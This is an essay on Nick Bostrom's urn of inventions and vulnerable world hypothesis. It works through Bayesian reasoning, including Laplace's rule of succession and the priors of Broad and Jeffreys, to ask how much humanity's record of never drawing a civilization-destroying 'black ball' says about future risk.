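# What Never Having Drawn a Black Ball Tells Us About the Urn of Inventions

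## What are the urn of inventions and the black ball?

The urn of inventions is a metaphor for technological progress from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It pictures human creativity as a hand drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, from mixed blessings to the moderately harmful. A black ball would be an invention that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it", and humanity does not seem to have drawn one yet. Whether this is a reason to expect safe draws in future is a question for probability theory, and the answer depends a good deal on how we define a ball, a draw and a black ball.

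In the basic version of the picture, nobody can see into the urn, so the color of a ball comes as a complete surprise to whoever draws it. Nobody can put a ball back either, because people cannot un-invent things. A society that lost a dangerous piece of knowledge would probably rediscover it once it resumed the research. In statistical terms, balls are therefore drawn without replacement. Each safe ball drawn leaves fewer safe balls in the urn, so a black ball, if there is one, makes up a growing share of what remains. Bostrom later refines the picture with balls whose texture hints at their color, strings that tie some balls together, and an urn shaped like a tube.

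Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ways of organizing people, ideologies and memes as well as machines, and any of these could in principle be a black ball. This makes the draws hard to count, because the germ theory of disease could be one ball or one for each of the discoveries behind it. It also means that humanity could stop drawing only by nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so damaging that it would be an existential catastrophe in its own right.

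The record of never having drawn a black ball is that of humanity as a whole. European ships and weapons ruined the indigenous societies of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and Bostrom is willing to call that a black-ball event for them, although others had drawn the ball. The people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde are closer to counterexamples. According to Jared Diamond, whom Bostrom cites, they cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom treats them as local cultures, not as civilizations in the relevant sense. If Diamond is right, the record is less clean when societies are counted separately.

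### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions. Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

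Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the secret. But he can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he gets through to President Roosevelt, as he and Einstein did in reality, and the government bans nuclear physics outside its own high-security laboratories. Students and lecturers shut out of their field speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Physicists abroad discover the method on their own. If the government confiscates glass and batteries instead, it can't collect them all because too many pieces are already scattered about. These measures fail, and people blow up many of the world's cities. In the optimistic scenario, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under close surveillance, with penalties such as execution on the spot for possessing the materials. In the pessimistic scenario, order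 collapses and factions keep fighting until nobody can build a bomb.

In this scenario, a few hundred people in a world of billions could end civilization without any of them wanting to. Each would need only some reason to destroy one city, such as extortion, hatred, delusion or curiosity, and they would not have to coordinate. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in civilization-destroying ways even if they would suffer greatly for it, and he expects any large and varied population to contain some.

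The ball drawn in the real 1930s was gray, but Szilard could not have known that on his walk, because nobody yet knew how hard physics made it to build a bomb.

A black ball could also cause disaster through governments, ordinary consumers or accidents, rather than nihilists with bombs. If a technology let a nuclear power destroy its rival's whole arsenal in one strike, mutual fear could push ordinary governments to strike first. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, millions of people driving cars and heating homes could have wrecked civilization, even though each did little harm. Bostrom also considers a physics experiment that accidentally sets off a process that destroys the planet. Analysts put the chance of this at almost zero, though he notes that their analysis could contain a hidden flaw.

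### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

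That condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavors.
2. Limited global governance. There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states when vital security interests are at stake.
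3. Diverse motivations. A large number of people and states act from a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many pursue their own money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

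So the bar is far above the worst disasters of the twentieth century but far below extinction. Bostrom sets it there because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance or world government, and he thinks a catastrophe well short of extinction would be enough. He names a stricter variant, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some level of technology leads by default to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its prospects. Anyone who believes the stricter version should also believe the ordinary one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

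The difference between the two versions affects what a clean record can prove. If an invention had killed a fifth of humanity in 1950, the survivors would have recorded it, but nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone. The ordinary hypothesis covers both kinds of event, and they are easy to confuse because Bostrom writes of inventions that "destroy" civilization when he introduces the urn and of "devastation" when he defines the hypothesis.

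The hypothesis would be bad news if true, but it wouldn't mean that civilization is doomed. "By default" means that a civilization that draws a black ball is headed for devastation if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. Bostrom lists four responses that could in principle stabilize it: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two and relies mostly on policing and governance. A period of vulnerability can also end because somebody develops an affordable defense.

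History therefore directly supports only the claim that no catastrophe has happened so far, which is different from the claim that no black ball has been drawn. Humanity has never left the semi-anarchic condition, so leaving it can't be how we survived a black ball. But a recent black ball might not have done its damage yet. Bostrom points out that such a technology could at first need specialized equipment and skills, and that several years might pass before an average person could master it. There is also a small chance that humanity drew a black ball and was lucky, since a black ball makes catastrophe "extremely likely" rather than certain. Otherwise, a black ball from long ago would have caused a catastrophe by now, so it seems fair to treat the older balls as white or gray and to be less sure about the newest.

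Bostrom denies that care or wisdom in technology policy had much to do with humanity's never having drawn a black ball. "We have just been lucky," he writes. *How vulnerable is the world?*, his essay with van der Merwe for the magazine *Aeon*, repeats the claim almost word for word. Both texts nevertheless leave open whether the hypothesis is true, adding that the available evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false. The remark about luck fits a little awkwardly with leaving the question open, since drawing only safe balls takes no luck if the urn holds no others.

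### Three questions about the urn

People tend to confuse three questions: whether the next ball is black, whether the urn holds any black balls at all, and, if so, how many. The answers can differ sharply. If an urn holds a million balls and only one is black, the next draw is almost certainly safe. The vulnerable world hypothesis is still true of that urn, and if people keep drawing for long enough, somebody will pull the black ball out. The number of black balls affects how long that is likely to take.

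Bayesian inference, a standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can deal with all of this, and a much smaller urn can introduce its vocabulary. Suppose a coin toss decided whether an urn holds ten white balls or nine white balls and one black. Each hypothesis then has a starting probability, or *prior*, of one half. A player draws five balls blindly, without putting any back, and all five are white.

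The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have had if the hypothesis were true. If the urn is all white, five white draws were certain, and the likelihood is 1. If the urn has a black ball, the likelihood is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 1/2.

The black ball is equally likely to come at any of the ten places in the drawing order. Five of those places come after the fifth draw, so the chance that the black ball is not among the first five drawn is one half.

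Dividing one likelihood by the other gives the *Bayes factor*, here 1 divided by 1/2, or 2. It measures how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over the other. Multiplying the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives their ratio afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out this rule in its general form. Even odds become two to one for the all-white urn. A hypothesis's probability after the evidence is its *posterior*, here two thirds for the all-white urn and one third for the urn with a black ball.

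The player can also work out the chance that the next ball is black. There is a 1/3 chance that the urn holds a black ball, and if it does, that ball is one of the five that remain. The chance of drawing it next is therefore 1/3 × 1/5, or 1/15, a little under 7 per cent. Before the first draw, the chance was 1/2 × 1/10, or 5 per cent. Five safe draws have made it less likely that the urn contains a black ball but more likely that the next ball is black, because only half the balls remain. In an urn with a vast number of balls, five draws would barely change either figure.

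A third urn, with five white balls and five black, shows why the number of black balls matters. The chance of drawing all five white balls first is 1 in 252, so the Bayes factor against this urn, compared with the all-white one, is 252. The factor against the urn with a single black ball was only 2. Five white draws in a row therefore nearly rule out an urn with many black balls but are only weak evidence against an urn with one.

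A record of safe draws cannot prove that an urn is safe until every ball has been drawn, but one bad draw proves that it is unsafe. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’ or ‘determinist’ hypothesis* (2015) gives the example of a statistician's urn that contains either 10,000 red balls, or 100 red balls and 9,900 of other colors. Drawing one red ball favors the all-red urn by a factor of 100 without proving anything, while drawing a ball of any other color proves that the urn is the mixed one.

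How much a long run of safe draws tells us depends on which compositions we considered possible to begin with. *More lessons from the six box toy experiment* (2017) considers someone who draws from one of six boxes without knowing which, and tracks the probability of each composition separately from the probability of each color on the next draw. White is the surprising color there, so it corresponds to the black ball in the urn of inventions. After 100 black balls in a row, the chance that the next will be white is about 4 in 100 billion. The chance is so low because every box that contains both colors has at least one white ball in five, and such a box would almost never yield 100 blacks in a row. Black balls in the urn of inventions could be much rarer than that. An urn with one black ball in a million would produce 100 safe draws 99.99 per cent of the time, so 100 safe draws are almost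 no evidence against it.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that the ten-ball urn had a black ball would still be 98 per cent sure after the five white draws, even though they applied the same Bayes factor of 2 as everybody else. In a well-designed experiment people agree on the likelihoods, and any remaining dispute is about their priors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. With inventions the likelihoods are also in doubt, because nobody knows how many balls the urn holds or whether they come out in random order.

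## What does a run of safe draws say about the next ones?

Two centuries before Bostrom, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the next ball drawn from an urn is to be black, if the urn holds white and black balls in unknown proportions and every ball so far has been white. His method gives a probability that shrinks as the run gets longer but never reaches zero. Dividing the number of black balls drawn by the number of draws would give zero after a single white ball, which is too little evidence to prove the next draw safe.

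### The rule of succession

Suppose every draw has the same unknown chance, p, of producing a black ball. Laplace used a *uniform prior*, meaning that every value of p between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely. If p were known, the chance of n safe draws in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all possible values of p gives 1/(n + 1).

The average follows from a short integral, but there is also a way to see it without calculus. Pick p at random between 0 and 1, then pick another random number in the same range for each draw, and call the draw black if its number is below p. All n draws are safe only if p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 safe draws in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the chance of the longer run by the chance of the shorter one gives the chance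 that a run of n safe draws continues:

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

By Laplace's *rule of succession*, the chance that the next ball is black is therefore 1/(n + 2). *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) also gives the full posterior density for the chance θ of a safe draw, (n + 1)θⁿ. As n grows, the density concentrates near θ = 1, but no finite run makes another safe draw certain.

Statisticians often use a simpler formula for the same situation, the *rule of three*. If something has not happened in n trials, 3/n is roughly a 95 per cent upper bound on its chance per trial. So if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the rate of bad reactions is probably below 1 in 500. This is because if the chance were as high as 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. The approximation is good once n is above about 30.

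| Safe draws so far | Chance that the next is black, 1/(n + 2) | Upper bound, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 100 | 0.98 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The upper bound is about three times Laplace's estimate because it is the highest chance that fits the record reasonably well, while his estimate is an average over all the chances that fit. The rule of three needs no prior, but it can't give the probability that the next ball is black.

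Laplace put each ball back before drawing again, which nobody can do with an invention. But his formula also holds exactly when balls are not put back, if every possible number of black balls is assumed to be equally likely. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts how the philosopher C. D. Broad derived this result in 1918 for a finite urn of any size.

Safe draws had the opposite effect in the ten-ball urn discussed earlier, where five of them raised the chance of a black ball on the next draw from 5 per cent to almost 7, because the player knew that the urn held at most one black ball. If the urn could hold any number from none to ten, with all eleven possibilities equally likely, the chance of drawing a black ball first would be one half. Five safe draws would rule out urns with more than five black balls and make those with four or five very unlikely, so the chance of a black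 ball on the next draw would fall to 1/7. Safe draws reassure us about the next draw only to the extent that we initially thought the urn might hold many black balls.

### How long can the run be expected to last?

The same division works for longer stretches. The chance of n + m safe draws in a row is 1/(n + m + 1), so after n safe draws the chance that the next m are all safe is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

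When m equals n, the chance that the next m draws are all safe is close to one half. After 20 safe draws, the chance that the next 20 are all safe is 21/41, or 51 per cent. After 1,000, the chance for the next 1,000 is 1001/2001, or 50.02 per cent. A longer record makes each draw look safer, but doubling it takes more draws, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same result as a median. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the run lasts at least n more draws is about one half. The chance that it reaches three times its present length is about one third, and the chance that it reaches ten times is about one tenth. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. Ord shows that this can happen without things becoming more robust with age, although people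 often explain it that way. The chance of drawing a black ball from Laplace's urn is the same on every draw, so the estimated risk falls only because a long run of white balls is evidence against the higher values of p.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. But Zabell calculates that the same formula gives a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

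Later writers ridiculed the sunrise calculation, often without quoting Laplace's next sentence, in which he adds that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the count. We know more than that about inventions, such as that a new cheese recipe is very unlikely to end civilization. The logician Augustus De Morgan, who popularized Laplace's work in England, called such probabilities minima that other knowledge could raise. That is right for sunrises, but what we know about nuclear physics or pathogens could just as well lower the chance that the next draws are safe.

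### What counts as one draw?

To use the formula we have to count the draws so far, and there is no obvious unit. A draw could be a patent, a field of research or a transformative technology such as the steam engine. If, for illustration, history contains 20 transformative technologies, 1,000 fields or 10 million patents, the chance that the next draw is black is 1 in 22, 1 in 1,002 or about 1 in 10 million, depending on the unit.

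Most of this disagreement arises because the next draw covers a different amount of invention in each case. If 10 million patents came with 20 transformative technologies, the next transformative technology should come with another 500,000 patents. By the formula for m further draws, the chance that at least one of those patents is black is 4.8 per cent. Counting fields, of which 50 would come with the next transformative technology, also gives 4.8 per cent, and counting the technology itself as one draw gives 4.5 per cent. Counting in smaller units lowers the risk per draw but raises the number of draws still to come by about the same factor.

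The agreement is imperfect, especially when there are few draws. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate this with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 per cent. Dividing the decade into N trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as N grows.

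They got different answers from the same record because their priors were different. Ada's prior was uniform over the chance of an earthquake in a decade, so she gave an earthquake-free decade a chance of one half. Byron's was uniform over the chance in a year, so he gave an earthquake-free decade a chance of only 1/11. A prior that is uniform for one unit of time is not uniform for another. Hutter (2006) objects more generally, in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, that a uniform prior for a quantity is not uniform for its square root.

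Sevilla and Erdil recommend replacing the count of trials with the length of the record. If nothing has happened during a period T, the chance that nothing will happen during a further period t is 1/(1 + t/T). For inventions, T and t can be amounts of inventive activity rather than years. If the future holds a quarter as much invention as the past, the chance of getting through it safely is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. Counting 20 past draws and 5 future ones gives 81 per cent. The size of the unit hardly matters, then, unless we treat the whole history of invention as a handful of draws.

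### How much does the prior matter?

The choice of prior makes a much bigger difference than the size of the unit. A uniform prior gives the first draw an even chance of being black, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that this is why the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. For the urn of inventions, a uniform prior implies that the first stone tool had a 50 per cent chance of destroying the people who made it, which hardly anybody would accept.

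*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that the uniform prior gives too little weight to probabilities near zero. Under that prior, a chance between 0 and 0.0001 is no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes produce a result only in rare edge cases, so it is more natural to expect a chance very close to zero than one very close to 0.3456. A black ball might well be such an edge case, because an invention has to be both extraordinarily destructive and hard to control to count as one.

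Statisticians have also proposed other priors to express ignorance. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight than the uniform prior on values of p near 0 and 1. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that this prior is flat for arcsin(2p − 1) instead of for p. Under it, the chance of n safe draws in a row is close to 1/√(πn) when n is large. After n safe draws, the chance that the next n are also safe is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71, compared with about one half under the uniform prior.

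Both priors belong to a family that the English logician W. E. Johnson described. If every draw is either safe or black, Johnson's formula puts the chance of a black ball after n safe draws at

k/(n + 2k),

where k can be any positive number. It is as if the record included k imaginary black balls and k imaginary safe ones from the start. Setting k = 1 gives Laplace's rule, and k = 1/2 gives the Jeffreys version. For a long record, the chance that the run doubles is about 1/2ᵏ, so it is 93 per cent for k = 0.1 and approaches 100 per cent as k approaches zero. The limit itself is the Haldane prior, which gives an absurd result here. After a single safe draw, it makes all later draws certain to be safe.

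Every prior in this family still gives the first draw an even chance of being black. To start with a lower chance, we can build a prior from one imaginary black ball and 999 imaginary safe ones. The first draw then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, and after n safe draws the next one has a chance of 1/(n + 1,000). We can also spread the weight evenly over powers of ten, so that the chance of a black ball is as likely to be between one in a billion and one in 100 million as between one in ten and certainty. Bostrom suggests a prior of roughly this shape for a different unknown, how many people willing to cause destruction it would take for a new technology to devastate civilization. The table shows what each prior implies after 100 safe draws.

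| Prior | Chance that the next draw is black | Chance that the next 100 are all safe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.98 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Jeffreys | 0.50 per cent | 71 per cent |
| One imaginary black ball, 999 safe | 0.09 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Even over powers of ten, from one in a billion to one | 0.06 per cent | 96 per cent |

A longer record would settle some of these disagreements but not all. After 10,000 safe draws, the 999 imaginary balls have little effect, and the chance that the run doubles falls to 52 per cent, close to Laplace's figure. The Jeffreys figure, however, stays at 71 per cent however long the record gets. A record without a black ball can show that p is small but not how small, so people who began with different views about very small values of p will keep disagreeing.

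Some priors give a lower chance of future safety than Laplace's rule does. Ord points out that the lengthening effect depends on the prior allowing p to be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone certain that at least one invention in a hundred is black can't give the next hundred draws more than a 37 per cent chance of being safe, whatever the record. Such certainty seems hard to justify. At the other extreme, none of the priors in the table gives any weight to p being exactly zero, which would mean the urn held no black balls.

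I don't think the uniform prior deserves any special trust. Its consequence for the first stone tool is a good reason to put more weight near zero, so one half is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the next draws, if there are as many as in the past, will all be safe. How much too low is a matter of judgment.

### From draws to years

People usually want to know about the next century rather than the next hundred draws. If inventions arrived at a steady pace, we could count years instead of draws. After ten thousand safe years, Laplace's rule would give an even chance of another ten thousand, and a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the coming year.

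We have not drawn from the urn at a steady pace. Bostrom writes that we reach in again with every act of invention, and he suggests picturing a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once, hoping for wealth and fame, instead of a single hand. The number of new balls doesn't rise in proportion to the number of prospectors, since several may reach for the same one, as other physicists would have done with Szilard's idea. But if the number of distinct inventions keeps growing faster, we will draw as many balls again in much less time than the first batch took.

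Suppose that the total number of inventions ever made doubles every 25 years. The next 25 years will then bring as many draws as all of history, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half that they are all safe. Over 50 years the chance is one quarter, and over a century, which would bring fifteen times as many draws as history so far, it is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. This amounts to a constant risk of 2.7 per cent a year, however long the safe record becomes. Each safe year lowers the estimated risk per draw, but the following year contains enough extra draws to cancel the improvement. Ord gets the corresponding result for risks in general. If the underlying risk per year rises as a power of time, we can still expect things that have lasted longer to have longer left, but we can't if it rises exponentially.

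The choice of unit matters once different units divide history in different proportions. Imagine two people who both use Laplace's rule and agree that no ball so far was black. One counts only transformative technologies and thinks they have come at an even pace for 10,000 years. The other counts every invention and thinks the total doubles every 25 years. The first calculates a 99 per cent chance that the next century will be safe, and the second calculates 6 per cent. They disagree about whether every small invention carries its own chance of being black or only rare breakthroughs do, and they can't settle this from the clean record. Switching to the Jeffreys prior raises the second person's figure only to 25 per cent.

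Rapid growth also means that many draws are too recent to count as safe yet. If a black ball takes ten years to do its damage and the total number of draws doubles every 25 years, about 24 per cent of all draws so far are still in doubt. We should count them as future draws, so the chance that civilization survives both these and the next 25 years of draws is 38 per cent instead of one half.

### What the rule assumes

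As the statistician R. A. Fisher remarked, the rule of succession is a mathematical consequence of its assumptions, so we can fault an application only where the assumptions fail. One assumption is that an invention made today is as likely to be black as one made in the Bronze Age. If dangerous inventions tend to come late, the early part of the record is weak evidence about the next draws, and the rule makes those draws look safer than they are.

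The draws must also be independent once p is fixed, so that one invention doesn't affect the color of another. If we don't know p, the draws are still connected, because each safe one is evidence about p. Johnson found a weaker condition, now called *exchangeability*, that can replace independence. It requires any two sequences with the same number of black balls to be equally probable, regardless of order. Zabell explains that this removes the need to show that nature resembles an urn. We only need to ask whether the order would change the probability we assign to a sequence. With inventions it probably would, since some become possible only after others, and a run of safe stone tools followed by a nuclear bomb is more believable than the reverse.

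Finally, a clean record is evidence of safety only if a different record could have been observed. The derivation gives a clean record a likelihood of (1 − p)ⁿ, and the record is reassuring only because this is low when p is high. Sevilla and Erdil point out that if a forecaster starts a record of pandemics at the first known one, that pandemic was certain to be in the record, so it shouldn't count when estimating how often pandemics occur. A clean record may likewise be no evidence against fatal draws, since nobody would be left to record one. Somebody who concluded that its likelihood was therefore 1, whatever the value of p, would learn nothing from it. After a thousand safe draws, they would still put the chance that the next one is fatal at one half, as Laplace's rule does before any draws.

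## Is a run of safe draws evidence that the urn holds no black ball?

A run of safe draws is evidence that the urn holds no black ball, but how strong that evidence is depends on how many black balls we thought the urn might hold. The rule of succession can't answer this question because it only covers the next draws. To ask about the whole urn, we have to assume it holds a definite number of balls, N. Suppose people have drawn n of them at random without putting any back, and all n were safe.

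### Broad's bag of counters

Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, solved this problem for a bag of counters. He used the bag as a simple case of reasoning about whether seeing some black crows could ever make it probable that all crows are black. A bag of N counters can hold any number of non-white ones from 0 to N, so there are N + 1 possible compositions. Broad assumed that the person drawing knows nothing about the bag and treated all the compositions as equally likely.

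This means that "no black ball" starts with a probability of 1/(N + 1). We also need the chance of n safe draws, averaged over all the compositions. Laplace's rule holds exactly here, so the first draw has a 1/2 chance of being safe, the second has a 2/3 chance if the first was safe, and so on up to n/(n + 1) for the nth. Multiplying these chances gives 1/(n + 1).

If the urn holds no black ball, n safe draws are certain. The probability that it holds none, given the clean record, is therefore the prior divided by the average chance of such a record:

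1/(N + 1) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

If an urn holds 10,000 balls and every possible number of black balls was equally likely at the start, then after 1,000 safe draws the chance that it holds no black ball is 1001/10001, or about 10 per cent. The chance that the next draw is safe is 1001/1002, or 99.9 per cent. Both can be true because we would expect about nine black balls among the 9,000 that remain. That is too few to matter much on any one draw, but anyone who emptied the urn would very probably find at least one.

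Broad noted that the result assumes the hand is equally likely to touch any counter and that only the drawing itself changes the contents between draws. If the non-white counters had collected in a pocket of the bag, a long run of white ones would be misleading. He thought that real observation doesn't meet the first condition, since nobody can observe crows that don't exist yet, and he showed that this can only lower the probability. Suppose that just 2,000 of the 10,000 balls were within reach when people made their 1,000 draws. The chance that all the reachable balls are safe is 1001/2001, about one half. We have no information about the other 8,000, so the chance that they are all safe is 1/8001. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 16,000, instead of 1 in 10. This assumes that the reachable balls tell us nothing about the rest, which is a harsher assumption than most people would make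 about past and future inventions.

Broad concluded that counting black crows can never make it probable that all crows are black, because the crows that will ever live vastly outnumber those anyone has seen. Something more about how nature works would have to be true. In the sequel, *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1920) wrote that induction would otherwise be no more than "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck".

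### Jeffreys's lump of probability

The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys thought the mistake was in the prior. Laplace's analysis allows us little confidence in a long run of further successes, and Jeffreys wrote that this "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Broad's prior gives "no black ball" the same probability as "exactly 4,317 black balls", 1 in 10,001, but people usually give a claim without exceptions a higher probability than that.

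*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the history of the remedy. In 1921, Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, influenced by Broad's paper, argued that a general law should have its own share of the prior probability. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a formula in 1932, and Jeffreys gave a version for a finite population a year later.

To apply it here, give "no black ball" half of the prior probability, and spread the other half evenly over every number of black balls from 1 to N. We already know that the chance of n safe draws, averaged over all N + 1 compositions, is 1/(n + 1). Taking out the all-safe urn, for which it is 1, and averaging over the N that are left gives

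(N − n)/(N(n + 1)).

The Bayes factor in favor of "no black ball" is the reciprocal of this, N(n + 1)/(N − n), which is about 1,112 for 1,000 safe draws from 10,000 balls. If the odds were even before any draws, the probability that the urn holds no black ball rises to 99.9 per cent. The chance that the next ball is black is then about one in a million, compared with 1 in 1,002 under Broad's prior.

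Predictions about longer runs change even more. In an example from Wagenmakers and colleagues, who assume an unlimited supply of cases, Laplace's rule gives only an even chance that ten successes in a row will be followed by eleven more. Putting half the prior probability on "no exceptions" raises that chance to 23/24, or about 96 per cent.

Broad and Jeffreys agree on the strength of the evidence. If we start with Broad's odds of 1 to 10,000 for an all-safe urn and multiply by 1,112, we get odds of about 1 to 9, which is his 10 per cent. Jeffreys gets 99.9 per cent by multiplying even odds by the same number.

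Jeffreys had scientific laws in mind. A claim of this kind may deserve a lump of prior probability because a single underlying reason could make it hold everywhere. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. It is harder to think of a single reason why every possible invention should be safe. The physics that makes nuclear bombs hard to build doesn't make dangerous pathogens any harder to build. Someone might still believe that destruction on a civilizational scale always takes the resources of a large state, or that defenses always arrive in time. Either belief would be a reason to put a lump of prior probability on "no black ball", but it would need support from something other than the number of safe draws.

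### One black ball or a hundred?

The 99.9 per cent is easy to misread because it mostly reflects evidence against urns with many black balls, while the vulnerable world hypothesis needs only one to be true. Spreading half the prior evenly over 1 to 10,000 black balls puts 99 per cent of that half on urns with more than 100. Such urns would almost certainly have produced a black ball within 1,000 draws, so 1,000 safe draws count heavily against them.

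We can see the difference by comparing "no black ball" with one exact number at a time. A single black ball escapes 1,000 draws from 10,000 if it is among the 9,000 balls left over, which has a chance of 0.9. The Bayes factor is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ten black balls must all be among the 9,000, which has a chance of

9000/10000 × 8999/9999 × … × 8991/9991 ≈ 0.35,

so the Bayes factor is about 2.9. For a hundred black balls the chance is about 1 in 40,000.

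The table also covers the case where people have drawn half the urn. Each probability starts from even odds between "no black ball" and the alternative in that row.

| Alternative to "no black ball" | Bayes factor, 1,000 of 10,000 drawn | Probability of no black ball | Bayes factor, 5,000 of 10,000 drawn | Probability of no black ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1.1 | 53 per cent | 2 | 67 per cent |
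| Exactly 10 | 2.9 | 74 per cent | 1,029 | 99.9 per cent |
| Exactly 100 | 39,800 | over 99.99 per cent | 2 × 10³⁰ | almost 100 per cent |
| 1 to 10,000, all equally likely | 1,112 | 99.9 per cent | 10,002 | 99.99 per cent |
| 1 to 10,000, smaller numbers likelier | 4.3 | 81 per cent | 14 | 93 per cent |

In the last row, the probability of each number of black balls is proportional to one divided by that number, so one black ball is ten times as likely as ten. This is closer than an even spread to the view that black balls, if there are any, are probably rare. A thousand safe draws then raise the probability of an all-safe urn from 50 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent under an even spread.

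Drawing half the urn without finding a black ball favors "no black ball" over "exactly one" by a factor of only 2, as it did in the ten-ball urn. People would have to draw 95 per cent of the urn safely to get a factor of 20. Under Jeffreys's prior, we are nearly certain before the first draw that the urn doesn't hold exactly one black ball, because that prior makes "none" 10,000 times as likely as "exactly one". The 1,000 safe draws multiply this ratio by only 1.1.

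Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula that shows the same thing for an unlimited urn. Their alternative to "no exceptions" has an adjustable number α, and larger values make exceptions rarer. After n safe draws in a row, the Bayes factor for "no exceptions" is n/α + 1, so it takes more draws to distinguish a safe urn from an unsafe one when the unsafe one is expected to have a smaller share of black balls. If α is 1, the alternative is Laplace's uniform prior, and 1,000 safe draws give a factor of 1,001. If α is 999, the alternative is the prior with one imaginary black ball and 999 safe ones, and the same record gives a factor of only about 2.

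### How many balls are in the urn?

The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the share of the urn, f, that people have drawn. The Bayes factor for no black ball against K black balls is close to 1/(1 − f)ᴷ, as long as K is small compared with the urn. With a tenth of the urn drawn, a run of safe draws gives a factor of 20 or more only against urns that started with at least 29 black balls. With a hundredth drawn, the minimum is about 300. The unit of counting matters little, because counting each ball as ten would multiply both the draws and the urn by ten.

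Nobody knows what share of the urn we have drawn. Bostrom calls the urn "giant" and doesn't put a number on it. One way to bound it is to count only the inventions that people will make if technological development continues, which is close to how he defines the vulnerable world hypothesis. On that count, if the future brings nine times as many inventions as the past, we have drawn a tenth of the urn. The total is finite as long as invention ends some day, but estimating it means forecasting how long civilization will last and how fast it will invent.

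We could instead count everything anyone could describe in, say, a thousand letters. That number is finite too, but it has more than 1,400 digits, so the share drawn so far is practically zero. Independent discoveries might help a little. If inventors who work separately keep arriving at the same ideas, the pool within their reach can't be huge. But this applies only to the ideas within reach at one time, and each new invention can bring others within reach.

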